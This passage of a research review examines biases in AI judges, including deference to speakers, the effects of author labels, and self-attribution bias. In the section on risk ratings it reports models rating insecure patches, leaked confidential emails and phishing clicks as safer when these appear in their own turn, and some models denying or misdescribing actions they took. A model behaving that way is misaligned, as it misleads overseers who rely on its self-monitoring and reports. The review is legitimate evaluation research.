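Comparing the two studies suggests that the wording of the statement prompt matters a great deal. Their speaker prompts are nearly identical, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with them on TruthfulQA is also close, at 75.1% on correct speakers and 67.3% on incorrect ones in *From Fact to Judgment*, and 74.9% and 68.7% in the preprint. The statement prompts differ more. The older prompt puts the question "Is this statement correct?" before the statement, while the newer one puts the statement first, in its own block. GPT-4o-mini accepted 60.2% of true statements with the older prompt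 and 66.8% with the newer one. It also accepted slightly more false statements with the newer prompt. Together, these changes lowered its DDS from 27.9 to 16.8.

Gemma's judgments of speakers also barely changed between the studies, but its score rose from 22.3 to 26.7. An update to the models could have contributed, but it would probably have affected the speaker version too. A better experiment would use several wordings of each version, including one in which Speaker 2 says the whole sentence "The correct answer to Q is A."

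### Taking sides in a Reddit dispute

The Reddit data does not have the difference in strength. It comes from r/AmIOverreacting, a forum where people post a conversation they had and ask whether they are overreacting. Rabbani and colleagues used 280 of these posts, rewritten in the third person, with the poster as Speaker 2 and the other person as Speaker 1. After the conversation, the judge read either "Speaker 1 is overreacting" or "Speaker 1 is NOT overreacting". One version of the prompt presented this sentence as a statement, and the other presented it as Speaker 2's words.

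All four models score at or near their highest here: +31 for GPT-4o-mini, +58 for GPT-4o, +69 for Qwen and +87 for Gemma. The preprint describes the effect as two to four times larger than on the benchmarks, and the ACL version as two to five times larger.

The verdicts this dataset treats as correct are crude. Rabbani and colleagues took the most popular comment's verdict on the poster and reversed it to get a verdict on the other person, although both people in a dispute can overreact. This makes the accuracies hard to interpret, but it doesn't affect the DDS. Every dispute appears with both opposite claims, and the score adds the increases in "yes" answers to both, regardless of which is true. With the speaker version, Gemma accepted 74.6% of the claims marked correct and 80.4% of those marked incorrect, so it must have agreed with Speaker 2 on both opposite claims in at least 55% of disputes.

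It is less clear whether this is deference to a speaker, because some judges seem to have read "Is Speaker 2 correct?" as "Is Speaker 2 in the right?" In one example, the judge's explanation is that the poster is "correct in feeling upset", which doesn't address the claim about the other person.

Rabbani and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, with Speaker 1 making the claim about the poster. All four scores became strongly negative, from −57 to −69. The researchers attribute the reversal to the judges' sympathy for the poster, who tells the story, and take it as support for the original design. It seems to me to be better evidence against calling the effect deference than for the design.

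Both results are consistent with a judge that sides with the poster, agreeing with whatever the poster says and disagreeing with whatever the other person says. A judge that deferred to speakers in general would have accepted more claims from either person.

### Speakers labelled as human or AI

Comparing speaker labels with each other is cleaner, because both sides use the speaker version and the wording of the statement version cancels out. Rabbani and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA. With the default labels, the score was 28.0. Calling Speaker 2 "User" raised it by 1.5 points and calling Speaker 2 "LLM" lowered it by 16.2, a difference of 17.7 points between the two labels. Naming a specific model lowered the score less, by 5.8 points for GPT-4o and 11.5 for Llama. Abstract labels or personal names changed it by about five points at most.

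The judge said yes about nine points less often when the speaker was labeled "LLM" rather than "User". The shift from the statement version was still positive for an LLM (28.0 − 16.2 = +11.8), so the judge accepted an LLM's answers more often than the same answers presented as statements. Rabbani and colleagues nevertheless describe the change as a swing from deference to skepticism.

They suggest that models treat disagreeing with a human as worse than disagreeing with an AI. The judge may instead use the LLM label as a sign that an answer to a trick question is less reliable, which would be sensible when it can't answer the question itself. Either way, the result matters for AI feedback because a model usually writes the training responses, and some judge prompts include this fact. The evidence is thin, though, since it comes from one small model and one benchmark. The baseline of 28.0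 also differs from the 16.8 in the preprint's main results for the same model and questions. It is almost identical to the 27.9 in the earlier study, so the label test may have used the older statement prompt.

### Explanations for the changed verdicts

Each judge gave a short explanation with its verdict. To find out why verdicts changed, Rabbani and colleagues collected 2,414 cases in which a judge was right about the statement but wrong about the speaker. For each case, GPT-4o-mini used both explanations to assign a code for the main cause. The researchers had developed the list of codes by reading more than 300 cases. The table shows the most common causes among the 2,410 cases that received a valid code.

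| Main cause | Wrongly accepted a speaker (1,910 cases) | Wrongly rejected a speaker (500 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes the same flaw but reaches the opposite verdict | 29.0% | 38.4% |
| Validates feelings or the situation instead of judging correctness | 27.0% | 7.8% |
| Contradicts a fact | 18.7% | 32.6% |
| Accepts the claim because a speaker made it | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Drops an earlier expression of uncertainty | 6.6% | 12.4% |

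Rabbani and colleagues conclude that deference comes from social accommodation and skepticism from faulty reasoning, so a remedy for one may not help with the other. The difference in the second row is large, but about a quarter of the wrongly accepted speakers come from the Reddit disputes, where the conversation is about people's feelings.

The explanations are also weak evidence about causes. The prompt asks for the answer first and the reasoning second, so a judge that follows this order is explaining an answer it has already given. The model that assigned the codes was also one of the four judges. Finally, the analysis leaves out verdicts that were wrong for the statement but right for the speaker, many of which came from the same shift toward "yes".

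### Reruns, rewordings and older models

Rabbani and colleagues set the temperature to 0 but have no repeat run as a baseline, and hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at this setting. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four newer judges ten times each at temperature 0. On a benchmark that compares pairs of responses, the rate of changed verdicts was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Earlier studies summarised in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1.

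The preprint reports flip rates from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 25.0% for Qwen. These are not directly comparable with rerun rates because they count only verdicts that went from right to wrong, as a share of questions, and each question has two pairs of verdicts. Combining these counts with the accuracies for each domain gives a rough estimate that about 13% of GPT-4o's verdicts and 23% of Qwen's changed in either direction. If 5% of verdicts would have changed on a rerun anyway, that would explain less than half of each model's changes, but a rate of 10% would explain most of GPT-4o's.

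Random changes can't explain the large scores, however, because they should move verdicts toward "yes" about as often as toward "no". *From Fact to Judgment* similarly treats the consistent direction as evidence of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with people, rather than sensitivity to the prompt. That doesn't follow, because an ordinary rewording can also push verdicts in one direction. For example, the newer statement prompt made GPT-4o-mini accept more true statements and more false ones, with no speaker involved.

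GPT-4o-mini is also sensitive to wording in pairwise comparisons. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested it and GPT-4.1-mini with two equivalent prompts, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. The test used only ten questions. Its pairs of responses were deliberately close, so the rate is probably higher than it would be for typical data.

All four models in the preprint date from 2024 or early 2025, and the two with the largest average scores have only 7 and 12 billion parameters. Small models are cheap to run and developers do use them as judges, but their scores are a poor guide to a current frontier model. GPT-4o's average is near zero, but some of its shifts are among the largest in the study, so its results are not grounds for assuming that the problem disappears with size. Many current judges also reason before choosing, which the models in this study were not prompted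 to do.

### Remedies

Rabbani and colleagues tested four remedies on Qwen. In an honesty prompt, they told it to think independently and ignore mistakes and opinions in the conversation. In a second prompt, they told it that no humans were involved, and they labeled the speakers "AI Agent 1" and "AI Agent 2" in the transcript. For the other two, they fine-tuned Qwen on transcripts from eight of the benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to output the right verdict, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it to prefer the right verdict to the wrong one.

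The averages below are calculated from the preprint's results for each benchmark, because its summary table mixes averages over nine and ten datasets.

| Remedy | Accuracy on speakers, nine benchmarks | Average DDS, nine benchmarks | Average DDS ignoring sign | DDS on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | +29.9 | 29.9 | +68.6 |
| Honesty prompt | 60.0% | +4.4 | 11.0 | +65.0 |
| Speakers labelled as AI | 59.0% | +19.8 | 20.7 | +56.4 |
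| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.2% | +9.7 | 23.4 | +134.6 |
| DPO | 77.4% | +23.8 | 27.6 | +137.9 |

The honesty prompt works best on the benchmarks, but its average of +4.4 is low partly because negative and positive scores cancel out. It pushed Qwen to −19 on maths and −10 on medical questions and left it at +23 on everyday social situations. Accuracy didn't improve, so the prompt mostly made Qwen say yes less often. Labelling the speakers as AI had a weaker effect and over-corrected only on the medical questions, by four points.

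The scores after fine-tuning are hard to interpret because Rabbani and colleagues applied the remedies only to the speaker version, so the scores compare the treated model's verdicts on speakers with the untreated model's verdicts on statements. On BBQ, the fine-tuned Qwen judged every correct and incorrect speaker accurately but still scored +22.3, because the untreated model had rejected too many true statements. On HaluEval, a set of questions with invented false answers, it was right about 98.7% of correct speakers and 97.0% of incorrect ones. A judge this accurate has hardly any bias left in either direction, although the preprint counts its score of −19.3 as over-correction into skepticism. Testing whether a remedy makes a judge consistent would require applying it to both versions.

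The gain in accuracy may also overstate what the model learned. In the preprint's example from HaluEval, the true answer is "1881" and the false one is a full sentence. If this is typical, a model could learn to recognise false answers by their form. However, supervised fine-tuning also raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, which was not in the training data, from 67.3% to 93.4%.

The gain from fine-tuning did not carry over to Reddit, where accuracy stayed at about 50%. The fine-tuned model accepted 88.2% of the claims marked correct and the same share of those marked incorrect. In at least 76% of the disputes, it agreed with Speaker 2 both when Speaker 2 said the other person was overreacting and when Speaker 2 said the opposite.

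## The same text credited to different authors

Rabbani and colleagues labelled a speaker as either "User" or "LLM" while keeping the text and the question the same. Other researchers have varied nationalities, job titles, dates and filenames in the same way.

### Political statements by people from different countries

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large each write 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as mask rules and the war in Gaza. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0 to 1. It rated every statement once without an author and nine more times with an author given in the prompt, such as "a person", "a person from France" or an unspecified LLM.

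When no author was named, average agreement with the statements was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer. The label "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four judges, and most for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, whose average fell by 6.2 points out of 100. On international politics, the label lowered agreement by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.6 for o3-mini. It had no visible effect on environmental topics, and DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about Gaza when they were attributed to a Chinese person.

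Whether the text was credited to a person or an LLM made much less difference. Either label changed a judge's average by less than one point. Three of the judges agreed a little less with the text when it was credited to an LLM than when it was credited to a person.

The judges' explanations suggest why nationality mattered more. DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty 0.85 when it was credited to "a person" and 0 when it was credited to "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 gave a case for universal public healthcare 0.95, then 0 when it was credited to "a person from the USA", on the grounds that it didn't fit the American system. Germani and Spitale think the judge rates the statement from the viewpoint it expects the author to hold. If so, the score reflects whether the author would be likely to make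 the statement instead of whether the judge agrees with it, as the prompt requested, and this error is different from a general bias against Chinese authors. The examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how often this happens.

Agreement also started so high that an author label could lower it far more than raise it. The ratings measured agreement, while most AI feedback labels measure quality or helpfulness, so the 24-point drop may not carry over to them.

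### Labels on two competing answers

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the better of two human-written texts. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of questions and explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The prompt included a sentence about each text's source, for example that a human wrote Response 1 and that Response 2 came from an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the two labels without moving the texts.

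They define the *verdict shift rate* as the share of verdicts that flip when the credited authors are swapped, but they calculate the net change in how often the judge picks the first text. GPT-4o picked the first text 62% of the time when it was credited to an expert and the other to an unknown author, and 44% of the time after the swap, a shift of 18 points. At least 18 of the 100 verdicts changed, and more may have, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

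| Favoured label | GPT-4o, answers | Gemini, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert over unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over LLM | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| LLM over unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Written in 2025 over written in 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

Marioriyad and colleagues rank the credited sources in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown. The preference for humans over LLMs in stories is clear enough, but the evidence for the two ends of the ranking is weaker. The expert and human labels were never compared directly, and expert ranks first because of one judge on one dataset. The LLM label beat the unknown label by only four or five verdicts per hundred in each comparison. Even if exactly five verdicts changed and all moved the same way, random changes would produce such a one-sided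 result about 6% of the time. All four comparisons do point in the same direction, which is some evidence that LLM ranks above unknown.

A label never appeared in either judge's reasons, which were about clarity, fluency or completeness. The prompt required the verdict before the reason and listed correctness and clarity as criteria, so a reason about the author would have been off-topic. DeepSeek's remarks about Chinese authors show that a judge's explanations do sometimes reveal that it used a label, so reading them will catch some label effects and miss others.

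*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) found a larger shift when AI models judged literary style. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* retells one small incident in 99 styles. The researchers took 30 of these, had GPT-4 write its own versions, and asked 13 AI models which version fitted the style better. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with the labels reversed. The difference between the two labelled conditions was 34.3 points for the models and 13.7 points for human participants, who showed the same bias. These labels named Queneau, who is famous, but plain "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" labels shifted the models' choices by a similar amount.

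Source labels had a much smaller effect in a medical test by Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*. They showed GPT-4o 92 multiple-choice cases it had got wrong, each with its earlier answer and the correct one. Without source labels, it chose the correct answer in 34.8% of cases. When the prompt credited the wrong answer to the AI and the correct one to a physician, it chose the correct answer in 29.3% or 31.5% of cases, depending on the order.

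The difference is three to five cases, too few to establish that the labels had any effect. GPT-4o also stuck with its wrong answer about 65% of the time when nothing marked the answer as its own. Most of its preference for that answer must therefore come from the answer itself, presumably because whatever misled the model the first time misled it again.

### A speaker renamed "Me"

In the Reddit disputes, judges seemed to side with the person telling the story. Farzi, Dietz and Carton of the University of New Hampshire tested this more directly in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*. They took arguments between Wikipedia editors that end in a personal attack and replaced one editor's username with "Me", leaving the messages unchanged. Four models then answered three questions about each argument. The table gives the percentage of answers that recognised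 the attack or named the attacker.

| Question | Usernames only | Attacker is "Me" | Another editor is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the conversation end in a personal attack? | 75.8 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Who made a personal attack? | 78.5 | 72.0 | 78.5 |
| Whose behaviour was more problematic? | 66.7 | 58.5 | 70.5 |

The judges assigned the attacker less of the blame when it was named "Me", and the effect was slightly larger when the researchers removed the attack from the transcript (48.2% to 38.3%). The name hardly affected whether the judges detected an attack. Farzi and colleagues conclude that the bias grows as the question becomes more subjective.

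The answer options may also explain the result. The first question takes a yes or no, while the other two require a name, and one of the choices is "Me". A small model may avoid "Me" because it is an odd answer, whoever it refers to. The researchers found something like this when they used "Me" for an innocent editor. In arguments between two people, avoiding "Me" leaves only the attacker, and accuracy at naming the attacker rose by 13.1 points. With six people, accuracy fell by 0.7 points. A control with another short name, such as "Editor", would help to show whether the models were protecting the narrator or avoiding the word "Me".

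Farzi and colleagues also report that 26.8% of the judgments that initially blamed the attacker changed when the attacker became "Me". Some would have changed anyway, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7. On the yes-or-no question with the attack removed, 17.1% of the initial "yes" judgments changed, even though the overall rate of "yes" moved by only 0.2 points. The drop in average blame, from 66.7% to 58.5%, is therefore the safer measure of bias.

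### Why the effects differ so much in size

Several of these studies compare a human label with an AI label, so their results can be put side by side. The table also includes *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), in which Popov asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in 90 AI-written texts. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_ChatGPT".

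| Study | What the judge does | Advantage of a human label over an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Germani and Spitale | Rates agreement from 0 to 1 | Less than 1% of the scale |
| Popov | Rates writing from 0 to 10 | 1.1% to 1.3% of the scale |
| Marioriyad and colleagues | Picks the better answer or story | 4 to 22 percentage points |
| Haverals and Martin | Picks the better match for a style | 34.3 percentage points |

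Much of the gap between the upper and lower rows could come from the response format. Suppose a text scores 0.12 points higher on a ten-point scale when labelled human than when labelled AI, about what Popov found. In a pairwise test, the labels add 0.12 to one text's lead, and swapping them subtracts 0.12 instead. The swap therefore changes the winner of every pair whose texts would score within 0.12 points of each other without labels. If the leads are spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5, that is 24% of pairs. If they are spread evenly between −5 and +5, it is 2.4%. A bias that looks trivial on a rating scale can therefore look large in a forced choice if the texts are close. Haverals and Martin's texts were very close on average, since judges who saw no labels split almost evenly.

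These effects also depended on the subject. Nationality had its largest effects on disputed questions of foreign policy. Crediting a text to a human made GPT-4o more likely to choose it, with a larger effect for stories than for explanations. The dates had larger effects on explanations than on stories, probably because facts, unlike stories, go out of date.

Even when a question has a correct answer, a flattering name can sway an AI judge that can't work out the answer itself. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), AI judges scored strategies for defending computer networks, where the best strategy was known. They often scored a weak strategy with a flattering name higher than the best one.

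Weak judges' verdicts tend to change more with the label, though none of these studies varies judge strength alone. When the attacker was labeled "Me", Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B blamed the attacker 19.6 and 18.2 points less often, while GPT-4.1 mini's rate changed by only 2.1 points. But the rate for Mistral-7B, another small model, changed by only 3.1 points. Newer judges still respond to labels. In the medical study, Claude Sonnet 5 switched to a domain specialist's answer in 14.4% of the cases where they disagreed, compared with 12.8% for the much older GPT-4o.

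### When an author label is evidence

A judge that can't check an answer may be right to consider who gave it. Take a multiple-choice question with five options, like those in the medical study. Suppose a source is right with probability a, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong options. When the source picks an answer, the odds that this answer is correct should be multiplied by

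a / ((1 − a) / 4) = 4a / (1 − a).

The factor is 4 for a source that is right half the time and 16 for one that is right 80% of the time. For a source that is right 20% of the time, which is the rate expected from guessing, the factor is 1 and the source should have no effect. A judge that has already worked out the answer is nearly certain, so even a factor of 16 should rarely change its verdict.

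Some results from Zhu and colleagues fit this well. When the prompt said that a physician had been right in nine out of nine earlier cases and the model wrong in all of them, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected 69.5% of its mistakes and gave up 11.1% of its correct answers. When the physician had been wrong in all nine cases, GPT-4o's accuracy was 14.3 points lower with that physician's correct answer than with no opinion. Moving away from the physician's answer was still a sensible response to such a record, since the factor is below 1.

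The formula also shows that some of these effects are mistakes. A medical student's opinion is surely better than a guess, so a correct answer from a student should raise accuracy at least slightly. Instead, it lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points for GPT-4o and 4.2 for Claude Sonnet 5 (roughly 10 and 13 of the 308 questions). GPT-4o also adopted a wrong answer in 10.9% of cases when it came from an American physician and 8.4% when it came from a Cameroonian physician, although the prompt gave no reason to think either was more accurate.

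Even a reliable author label can cause problems in training. If an expert makes a false claim and the expert's name raises its score, training rewards the false claim, and the policy learns from the claim without the name. An author label is more defensible when the developer wants the judge to defer to it, as with the reference answer that Olmo 3's judge receives and is supposed to treat as correct. When comparing two responses on their merits, the judge should ignore who wrote them.

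### Labels in real labelling prompts

Developers' published labelling prompts rarely credit a response to an expert or to someone of a particular nationality. The candidates are usually labelled "Response 1", "Summary 2" or "Assistant A", or both are described as answers from AI chatbots. Both candidates get the same kind of label, so a preference for human authors can't favour one over the other. The effects of 20 or 30 points above come from giving the two texts different labels, so they overstate the risk for these prompts.

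Naming the model credited with a text can bias its score. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the name "Claude" tended to raise a text's score and "Gemini" to lower it. In one comparison, texts by Claude fell from 60% to 18% when they carried Gemini's name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found a shift in the separate case where a judge is told that it wrote the text itself.

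Giving two texts the same author label is harmless only if it changes both scores equally, and Popov's results suggest that it often doesn't. In a first study with four human-written documents, crediting a document to a rival AI model raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score for an article about chess by 0.77 points and lowered its score for a teaching assignment by 0.11. Putting that label on both would therefore change the gap between them by 0.88 points. Each judge rated each version 152 times, so sampling noise can't explain this difference.

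Popov estimated how much of the variation due to labels was the same for every text. In the 90 AI-written texts, this share was about 63% for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, but only 18% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The rest depended on the text. But the texts covered different topics, and the labels' effects might be more alike for two responses to the same prompt.

Removing names and filenames is the easiest precaution, and *Structured but Fragile* used anonymous names in its main evaluation for this reason. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, an article about Germani and Spitale's study, suggests running each evaluation both with and without the source. Comparing the two runs would show a developer which labels depend on the author, but would double the number of evaluations. The comparison would not reveal an effect of "Assistant A" unless the second run also dropped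 the word "Assistant".

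## An output rated in the model's own turn or in a user's message

A developer can make a response look like the judge's own output, without labelling it, by placing it after the assistant marker in the chat template. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate the same work more favourably in their own turn than in a user's message. They call a favourable shift *self-attribution bias*.

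### One patch in three places

The main experiment uses SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs with tests that check whether a fix, or patch, works. Khullar and colleagues chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, to get many plausible but wrong patches. A model wrote a patch for each bug, and a model then rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale in one of three formats.

| Format | What the rating model receives |
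|---|---|
| User's message (baseline) | A new conversation in which the user presents a proposed patch and asks for a rating |
| Previous turn | The patch as the assistant's earlier message, then a user's request to rate it |
| Same turn | One request to write a patch and then rate it, so the rating follows the patch in the same reply |

The format determines who seems to have written the patch. The actual author can differ, because researchers can insert any text into an assistant turn, a technique called prefilling. Ratings are *on-policy* when a model rates its own output and *off-policy* when the output came from another model or a person.

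To see how the two variables separate, write B(M, N) for the effect of moving model N's patches into model M's own turn:

B(M, N) = M's average rating of N's patches in M's turn − M's average rating of the same patches in a user's message.

The same patches appear in both terms, so a general tendency to rate N's code highly cancels out. If the format affected all text equally, B(M, M) and B(M, N) would be the same. Khullar and colleagues found that B(M, M) was usually larger.

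The wording of the request also differs slightly between formats, from a "proposed" patch to "your patch". Ratings changed only slightly when the researchers tried several wordings of the baseline, such as asking the model to judge fairly or telling it that another model wrote the patch.

### Telling working code from broken code

Khullar and colleagues measured the quality of the ratings with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. Take one patch that passes its tests and one that fails, both at random, and call their ratings r⁺ and r⁻. Then

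AUC = P(r⁺ > r⁻) + ½ P(r⁺ = r⁻).

Random ratings give an AUC of 0.5, and ratings that always put the working patch first give 1. Adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the AUC, just as it doesn't change Bradley–Terry preferences, so the format can lower the AUC only if it shifts some patches' ratings more than others.

When a model rated its own patches, the AUC was 0.99 with the patch in a user's message, 0.92 with the patch in a previous turn and 0.89 with the patch in the same turn as the rating. If a developer used these ratings to build preference pairs, each with one working and one broken patch, about 1% of the pairs would be mislabeled with the patches in a user's message and about 11% with the patches in the same turn as the rating (counting half of any ties as wrong).

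The AUC fell because ratings rose most for patches that failed their tests. This may be partly because the scale stops at 10, so a working patch already rated 9 can gain only one point. The effect on training would be the same either way, because the ratings of broken patches would still move closer to those of working ones.

### Which model rated which code

For off-policy ratings, the AUC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats. The paper is inconsistent about which models produced these results. According to the plot's caption, GPT-5 wrote all the code and gave the on-policy ratings, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave the off-policy ones. The main text's description of the same plot names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge in both cases. The table follows the caption, which is more specific.

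| Judge | Author of the code | User's message | Previous turn | Same turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | not stated | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If the caption is right, the two rows use different judges on the same code, and Claude Sonnet 4 may be less sensitive to format than GPT-5. If the main text is right, the rows use the same judge on different code, and one set of patches may be harder to rate. The comparison within the first row is valid either way, because it involves one judge and one author.

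The same-turn figure of 0.99 is also puzzling, because the researchers write in the methods section that they could not prefill part of a reasoning model's reply and so present no off-policy results for this format. The previous-turn figures, 0.92 and 0.99, are the safer comparison.

Better evidence that authorship matters comes from grids in which each model rates its own patches and those of every other model. Ratings rise most when the judge and the author are the same. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Self-Attribution Bias*, the researchers add that models showed little leniency toward their own code when it was in a user's message, but were lenient when the same code was in the model's own turn.

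A reader of that post noticed that nearly every judge gave GPT-5's patches lower average ratings than patches from GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. That is odd if the ratings separate working code from broken code almost perfectly, because GPT-5 should write more working patches. The baseline AUC of 0.99 may therefore not be typical of the other judges.

### Ratings of risk and harm

Khullar and colleagues also had models rate how risky an output was. Putting an insecure patch in the model's own turn made a judge five times more likely to approve it in one setting. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of an email that disclosed confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline format, but as 0 when the email was in its own turn. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

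In some of the computer-use tests, a model denied having taken the action or replaced it with a safer one. The researchers excluded these cases, so the results cover only cases where the model accepted the action as its own.

The format can affect ratings even when the judge didn't write the output. Ratings also shifted in another set of computer-use scenarios, which contained only prewritten actions. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, a 2025 workshop version of the study, gives the example of clicking a phishing link, which models rated as 20% less risky when it appeared as something they had just done.

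Models can also rate an output more harshly when it appears in their own turn. When the researchers put prewritten essays in the models' own turns, seven of the ten models rated them as more harmful on average. The shifts ranged from 0.74 points in the essay's favour for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma 3 27B, and averaged about half a point against. The main text nevertheless describes shifts in the model's favour as more common in this test. That could be true of individual ratings if the unfavourable shifts were larger, but it doesn't summarise the averages well.

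### Telling the judge "you wrote this"

Telling a judge who wrote the text affected its ratings much less than moving the text did. Khullar and colleagues kept insecure patches in a user's message and told each judge that it had written them, told it that another model had, or said nothing about who wrote them. Each judge's average ratings in the three cases were typically within 0.5 points of each other on a ten-point scale.

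Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, got a similar result in a small pilot. They showed two models corrections to a draft and varied one sentence saying who wrote the draft. The models accepted 44.3% of valid corrections when told the draft was their own and 43.5% when told it was another model's.

A judge could therefore still be biased after a developer removes every author's name from its prompt, if the response remains in an assistant turn.

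Khullar and colleagues also varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could spend on hidden reasoning before it rated insecure code. The bias shrank with longer reasoning in some cases, but they found no consistent change. They suggest that long reasoning makes the situation less on-policy, because the conversation shown to the judge leaves out the reasoning that led to the patch.

### Commitment, recognition or wording

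The wording of the prompts probably explains part of the shift in some tests, since the essays and prewritten actions show that the format has some effect of its own. A user who presents a "proposed" patch, as in the baseline prompt, may seem to want criticism, while a follow-up question may seem to want reassurance. Khullar and colleagues reject this explanation because stricter wording should lower the ratings of all code, regardless of its source, and the gap often disappeared for code by other models.

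Another explanation is that models stay committed to answers they have already given. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this mainly with Gemma 3 12B. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then answered again after a message that sometimes included advice from another model. The researchers either left its first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". The model switched answers 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never switched when its first answer was visible and the message contained no advice.

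On an easy task, the researchers replaced the model's correct first answer with a wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer, so it wasn't just copying what it was shown. Seeing its answer also raised the model's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

In one variant, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from a different model. The effect disappeared, with switching rates of 33.2% for a visible answer and 31.3% for a hidden one. This seems to conflict with the weak effect of stated authorship in Khullar and colleagues' study. But there, telling the model that it had written text in a user's message was meant to create a commitment. Kumaran and colleagues' statement was meant to cancel a commitment to an earlier answer, which may be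 easier. The tasks also differ, since Kumaran and colleagues had the model choose between two numbers, while Khullar and colleagues had it rate code.

Commitment doesn't explain why authorship should matter when the text is in the judge's turn either way. A language model has no memory of writing a patch beyond what is in its input. If a researcher pastes the same patch into an otherwise identical conversation, the model performs the same computation as if it had generated the patch itself. The difference between how a model rates its own code and another model's code must therefore come from the code itself, such as its style or the probability the model assigns to it. Khullar and colleagues describe this as the model recognising its own answer in some way.

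Their grids do not isolate the effect of recognition, however. According to an appendix, the researchers told the judge in the cross-model experiments that a different model wrote the output. If they did so for every such rating, the smaller bias toward other models' code could come from that statement instead of the code, as in the variant by Kumaran and colleagues. A better test would put both models' code in the assistant turn without saying who wrote it, and check whether the bias grows with the probability the judge assigns to the text.

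### The self-correction blind spot

Models also correct fewer errors in their own turn than in a user's message. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake in both positions. For example, a user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the answer "3" appears either at the start of the assistant's reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, to which the model replies. Tsui measured the gap as

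blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error appears in its own turn instead of a user's message. For example, a drop from 80% to 20% is a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, and the figure was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models that allowed prefilling.

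This is related to self-attribution bias, but the task is different. A user who states a wrong answer gives the model an obvious reason to respond, but nobody asks the model to check an error in its own turn, and it can end the reply there. Khullar and colleagues ask for a rating in every format, so a missing request can't explain their result.

That difference may also explain why reasoning seems to help in one study but not the other. Reasoning models in Tsui's tests had small or negative blind spots. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot of ordinary models by 89.3%, and fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many with corrections, reduced it by 76.0%. All three make a model more likely to start checking. A judge asked for a rating has already been told to check, so its problem must have a different cause.

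Tsui inserted off-policy errors, which the tested model had not written itself, so that both positions would contain the same mistake. The large effect therefore doesn't depend on a model recognising its own text. When Tsui put errors that models had made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models fixed 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of these corrections might have come from trying the question again. Tsui treats the 64.5% as a property of the controlled test, not as an estimate of how often models miss their own mistakes in practice.

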